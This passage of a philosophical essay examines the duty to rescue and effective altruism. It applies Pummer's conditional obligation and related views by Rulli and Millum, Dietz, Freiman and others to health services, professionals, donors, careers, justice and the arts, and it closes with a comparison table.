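In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, Rulli and Millum (2014) use the case to criticise the "rule of rescue", the tendency to think we must save an identifiable person even at great cost. They argue that "identifiable" usually just means we happen to notice someone's need. People in Calcutta soon get used to the malnourished children in front of them, who are as identifiable as anyone. How vividly we notice a person's need is a fact about our psychology and gives us no reason to favour that person.

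They think governments have a different kind of duty of rescue. A government owes help to a whole population, and fairness to the others limits what it owes any one patient. Suppose a health service has $1 million left. It can pay for ten transplants, each with an even chance of saving the patient, or for care that will save twenty newborn babies. A private donor could perhaps keep the money, but the health service can't, because it collected the money to look after these people and loses nothing of its own by spending it. If it pays for the transplants, it saves about five people, and the parents of the twenty babies can object that their children had the same claim on the money.

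Sinclair's doubts about distant need don't excuse the health service either. Like the father whose child is in the bath, it has already taken responsibility for the people in its care, so it can't claim that it never engaged with them.

Rulli and Millum give some priority to the worst off, so the duty is not simply to produce as much health as possible. They don't say exactly when many smaller benefits should outweigh one costly rescue. They also hold that institutions are responsible first for their own members. At GiveWell's estimate of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, $1 million could save at least 180 people abroad, but Oregon's Medicaid programme may not spend its budget there. Its duty to spend well is stricter than a private donor's, but it covers fewer people.

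Cost matters again when a state decides how much to tax, because taxpayers bear it. But the state can spread that cost among them. Rulli and Millum note that taxpayers share the expense of a fire service, and imagine a scheme that would compensate a man who wrecked his sports car to save a child from a train. So a state can less often claim that a rescue would burden anyone too heavily.

### Professionals with patients of their own

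Rulli and Millum think that Oregon may have been justified in refusing the transplant, and that the boy's doctor could still have been justified in pressing for it, because doctors have special obligations to their patients. At least up to some threshold, a heart surgeon may do a transplant even if the same resources would save more lives through better sanitation. It also helps everyone if professionals don't have to think about allocation at each rescue, so firefighters shouldn't check a budget before they answer a call.

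The surgeon does less good than she could because she has a requiring reason to treat her own patient, not because helping strangers would demand too great a sacrifice. Other things are therefore not equal. They may be equal among her own patients. If she has enough of a drug to save either one patient of hers or two other patients of hers, her role gives her no reason to prefer the one.

A professional role can also remove the permission to do nothing. Firefighters have to take risks that a passer-by could refuse, and a lifeguard must go into the water. These duties are limited to the role, however. Rulli and Millum point out that a lifeguard has no special duty to people in burning buildings.

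The duties of some roles are unclear. In one of Rulli and Millum's cases, researchers studying malaria in Mali find that a participant has a severe heart defect that nobody in the country can treat, but they could fly her abroad for surgery. Rulli and Millum think a researcher who isn't wealthy needn't pay for this, though doing so might be praiseworthy. Suppose one of the researchers is willing to spend $40,000 on it, which could instead save at least seven people from malaria. Pummer's argument favours the seven if the participant is a stranger to him, but he may save her if he owes her something like what a doctor owes a patient. Rulli and Millum say the duties of medical researchers are still contested, so the case has no settled answer.

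### What donors owe together

Several people can each do the best they can and still do badly as a group. *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (Dietz 2019) gives an example with two donors. Each can give to GiveDirectly, which hands money to very poor people, or to a campaign against immigration restrictions that succeeds only if both support it.

| | Second donor gives to GiveDirectly | Second donor gives to the campaign |
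|---|---|---|
| First donor gives to GiveDirectly | Two people escape poverty | One person escapes poverty |
| First donor gives to the campaign | One person escapes poverty | Millions escape poverty |

If both donors give to GiveDirectly, both satisfy the conditional obligation, because neither could have done more good by switching alone. Yet together they could have lifted millions of people out of poverty with the same money. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete, though not mistaken. People should do the most good they can individually, but they also have a group obligation to do the most good they can together. These obligations don't conflict, because when a group achieves the best possible outcome, no member could have improved on it by acting differently.

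Some philosophers think only organised groups can have obligations. Dietz replies that effective altruist organisations, and perhaps the movement as a whole, would qualify.

Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, had already answered critics who wanted the movement to put more effort into political reform. He argues that effective altruism can recommend a person's efforts if they would help bring about a valuable reform, but that it is unreasonable to ask for efforts that would achieve nothing while people go without help. Dietz accepts this about individuals, so it doesn't answer his own objection. Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that a social movement isn't objectionably incomplete just because it takes no position on collective obligations. He adds that people could have individual duties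 to stand ready to cooperate, which would serve the same purpose as collective obligations.

Berkey is right that a movement doesn't need a full moral theory, but its members want to do as much good as possible, so they have to care about failures of coordination. Dietz suggests that they could use "team reasoning", in which a person does something because it is her part in the best group plan. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, objects that a donor still needs to know whether the others will do their part, and proposes a contract instead. Donors each pledge $5,000 to the campaign, and the organiser collects the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If they fall short, the donors keep their money and get a $200 bonus, which they can give to GiveDirectly. Pledging is then the best choice for each donor, without any appeal to collective obligations.

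This works if somebody knows what the reform will cost, and often nobody does. Dietz notes that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 US presidential election although her campaign outspent Donald Trump's by about $370 million. It would have been hard to write a contract that stated how much a different result would cost.

### Volunteering and careers

Freiman also applies Pummer's conditional obligation to time. In his example, hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and the community is building a fence around it. A volunteer could save several children as a lifeguard or join the builders, who will have too many or too few people whether or not she helps. Freiman takes no position on how many hours she owes, but thinks it would be wrong to spend any of her volunteering hours on the fence. He compares most political activism to building the fence and effective charity to lifeguarding.

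The verdict depends on the assumption that she can't affect whether the fence gets built. Suppose the fence needs a hundred builders and would save a thousand children, and there is a 1 per cent chance that exactly ninety-nine others will turn up. Joining them would then save ten children on average. If she would save only three as a lifeguard, she should build. Freiman accepts that the most good a person can do is sometimes political, so the conditional obligation doesn't rule out politics. Applying it requires estimating the odds, which is much harder for a campaign than for a bednet.

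Freiman's other example is Harriett, a heart surgeon who operates for free. If she takes time off from surgery to study the candidates and vote, a patient will die. Freiman thinks she should operate, which is plausible if the hour would otherwise go to surgery. But he doesn't say how much of her life she owes to others, so she may still be free to spend the evening watching a film, and it would be odd if she could do that but not use the same evening to vote. She can avoid this difficulty by treating voting as something she owes her fellow citizens, since Freiman limits his argument to duties of beneficence.

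The conditional obligation is harder to apply to careers. A job affects where people live, whom they meet and what they do all day, so two careers will seldom be equally good for the person choosing. Pummer also allows that autonomy may permit someone to choose music over medicine. The obligation applies more easily to a narrower choice. A nurse offered two equally attractive jobs, one in a well-staffed city hospital and one in a district where few nurses will go, should take the second if she would save many more lives there.

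Unlike Costless Good, Avoid Gratuitous Worseness isn't limited to people who make sacrifices, so it could also require a man who is indifferent between banking and nursing to become a nurse. Few people would accept that as readily as the verdict about the trains, but few are really indifferent between the two jobs.

### Working for justice

Crisp and Pummer argue that donors who would say they are fighting injustice, not doing people favours, should still care about effectiveness. On the view they call Effective Justice, everyone has a reason to promote justice for all people, and more reason to promote more of it, other things equal. In one of their cases, a country's institutions are about to allow more discrimination against women in promotions to top business jobs, and to deny women any legal right to free speech. Someone who can prevent only one of these has more reason to protect free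 speech.

They apply this to a donor with $60,000 to spend on justice in education. She could pay the fees of a fairly poor American student at an elite university, or give the money to Oxfam to build schools for hundreds of girls in developing countries. They think that, as far as justice is concerned, she has more reason to give to Oxfam. This doesn't by itself make the scholarship wrong. But they also think reasons of justice are serious enough to create obligations when nothing defeats them. If so, a donor who would lose nothing by choosing Oxfam seems to have a conditional obligation to choose it, much as she would if she gave out of kindness.

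Justice differs from kindness in some respects. A donation may reduce inequality but, as some critics of charity fear, strengthen an unjust economic system. Crisp and Pummer allow that these effects may involve two kinds of justice with no common measure, in which case there may be no answer to which gift promotes justice more. Justice also depends partly on past wrongs, so a donor may owe something to the American student in particular if she profited from wrongs done to his family.

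Crisp and Pummer's view fits people who fight injustice for others better than people who fight it for themselves. They compare a charity that campaigns for equal pay in Britain with one that helps poor women in Uganda to become health workers. A well-off donor may have more reason to support the second. But a British woman who campaigns because her employer underpays her isn't giving anything away, and it would be strange to tell her that she must either drop her complaint or take up a more serious one elsewhere.

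Some donors who care about justice would rather pay for political reform than for aid. Berkey points out that institutional reform takes a long time, so it mostly helps people other than those a gift could help now. A donor could reasonably choose reform anyway, but she can't say she owes it to the people who are poor today.

### Art and new people

The argument is weaker for the arts. Freiman thinks that a donor who sets aside 10 per cent of her resources for helping others does wrong if she gives half of it to an opera house with a $300 million endowment, because all of it should go to malaria relief. But if she loves opera, she could make the same gift from the other 90 per cent, just as she would buy tickets, and it would be permissible. If the obligation covers only what people give in order to help others, it depends partly on how donors classify their spending.

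If a donor gives to one of two orchestras when the other would have put on slightly better concerts, it is doubtful that she does anything wrong. Sinclair's explanation is that nobody has a claim to a better concert. Crisp and Pummer also say that reasons to promote beauty, if there are any, are less plausibly the serious kind that can create obligations.

The case of creating happy people led Pummer to let readers limit his principle to *existing* people who are not very well off. Under that restriction, a donor to fertility clinics does nothing wrong if she picks one that brings about fewer births, at least if we count only the benefit to the children.

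Taken literally, the restriction excludes too much. Suppose two buried drums of poison will start to leak in fifty years, one injuring ten people and the other a thousand, and a donor can pay to remove only one. None of these people has been born yet, but all of them will be born whatever she does. Removing the first drum instead of the second seems as wrong as it would be if they were alive now. The restriction would be better if it excluded only the good of being brought into existence, so that harms to people who will exist anyway still counted. Effective altruists who want to protect future generations from harm could then still use Pummer's argument, but those whose main aim is to increase the number of happy people could not.

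The table compares the main views in cases where all the options require the same sacrifice from the agent and no one's rights are at stake. Some verdicts extend a view to cases its defenders haven't discussed. The verdicts for the claims view rest on the assumptions that distant people in need have claims and that different people's claims add up.

| Agent or field | Common view | Pummer's view | Claims view |
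|---|---|---|---|
| Poor donor | May give anywhere or nowhere | May give nothing, but if she gives, must choose the better charity | The same, where people have claims |
| Very rich donor | May give anywhere or nowhere | Must give, and to the better charity | Must give to people with claims |
| Doctor at work | Must treat her own patients | Must treat her own patients, and save more of them if she can't save all | The same |
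| Foundation, or firm with a charity budget | Must give, but may choose where | Must choose the best charity its terms allow | The same, where people have claims |
| Health service | Must help its members, perhaps favouring urgent cases | Must spend effectively on its members | Must meet its members' weightiest claims |
| Volunteer | May help anywhere or nowhere | May stay at home, but if she helps, must go where she does much more good | The same, where people have claims |
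| Choice of career | Free | Free, unless a much better job would suit her equally well | Free, unless people have claims on her work |
| Work for justice | May join any cause or none | If she works for others, must choose the cause where she achieves much more | Must put the weightiest claims first, including debts |
| Two orchestras | Either | The much better one, unless we restrict the principle | Either |
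| Creating happy people | Free | Free, if we restrict the principle | Free |

Act consequentialism requires every agent in the table to do whatever has the best outcome. The surgeon would have to leave her patient if she could save more people elsewhere, and the health service would have to send its money abroad.

The all or nothing problem arises only for agents who may do nothing. If a health service saves one patient when it could have saved two others for the same money, it would not have done better to save no one, because it was never permitted to leave the money unspent.
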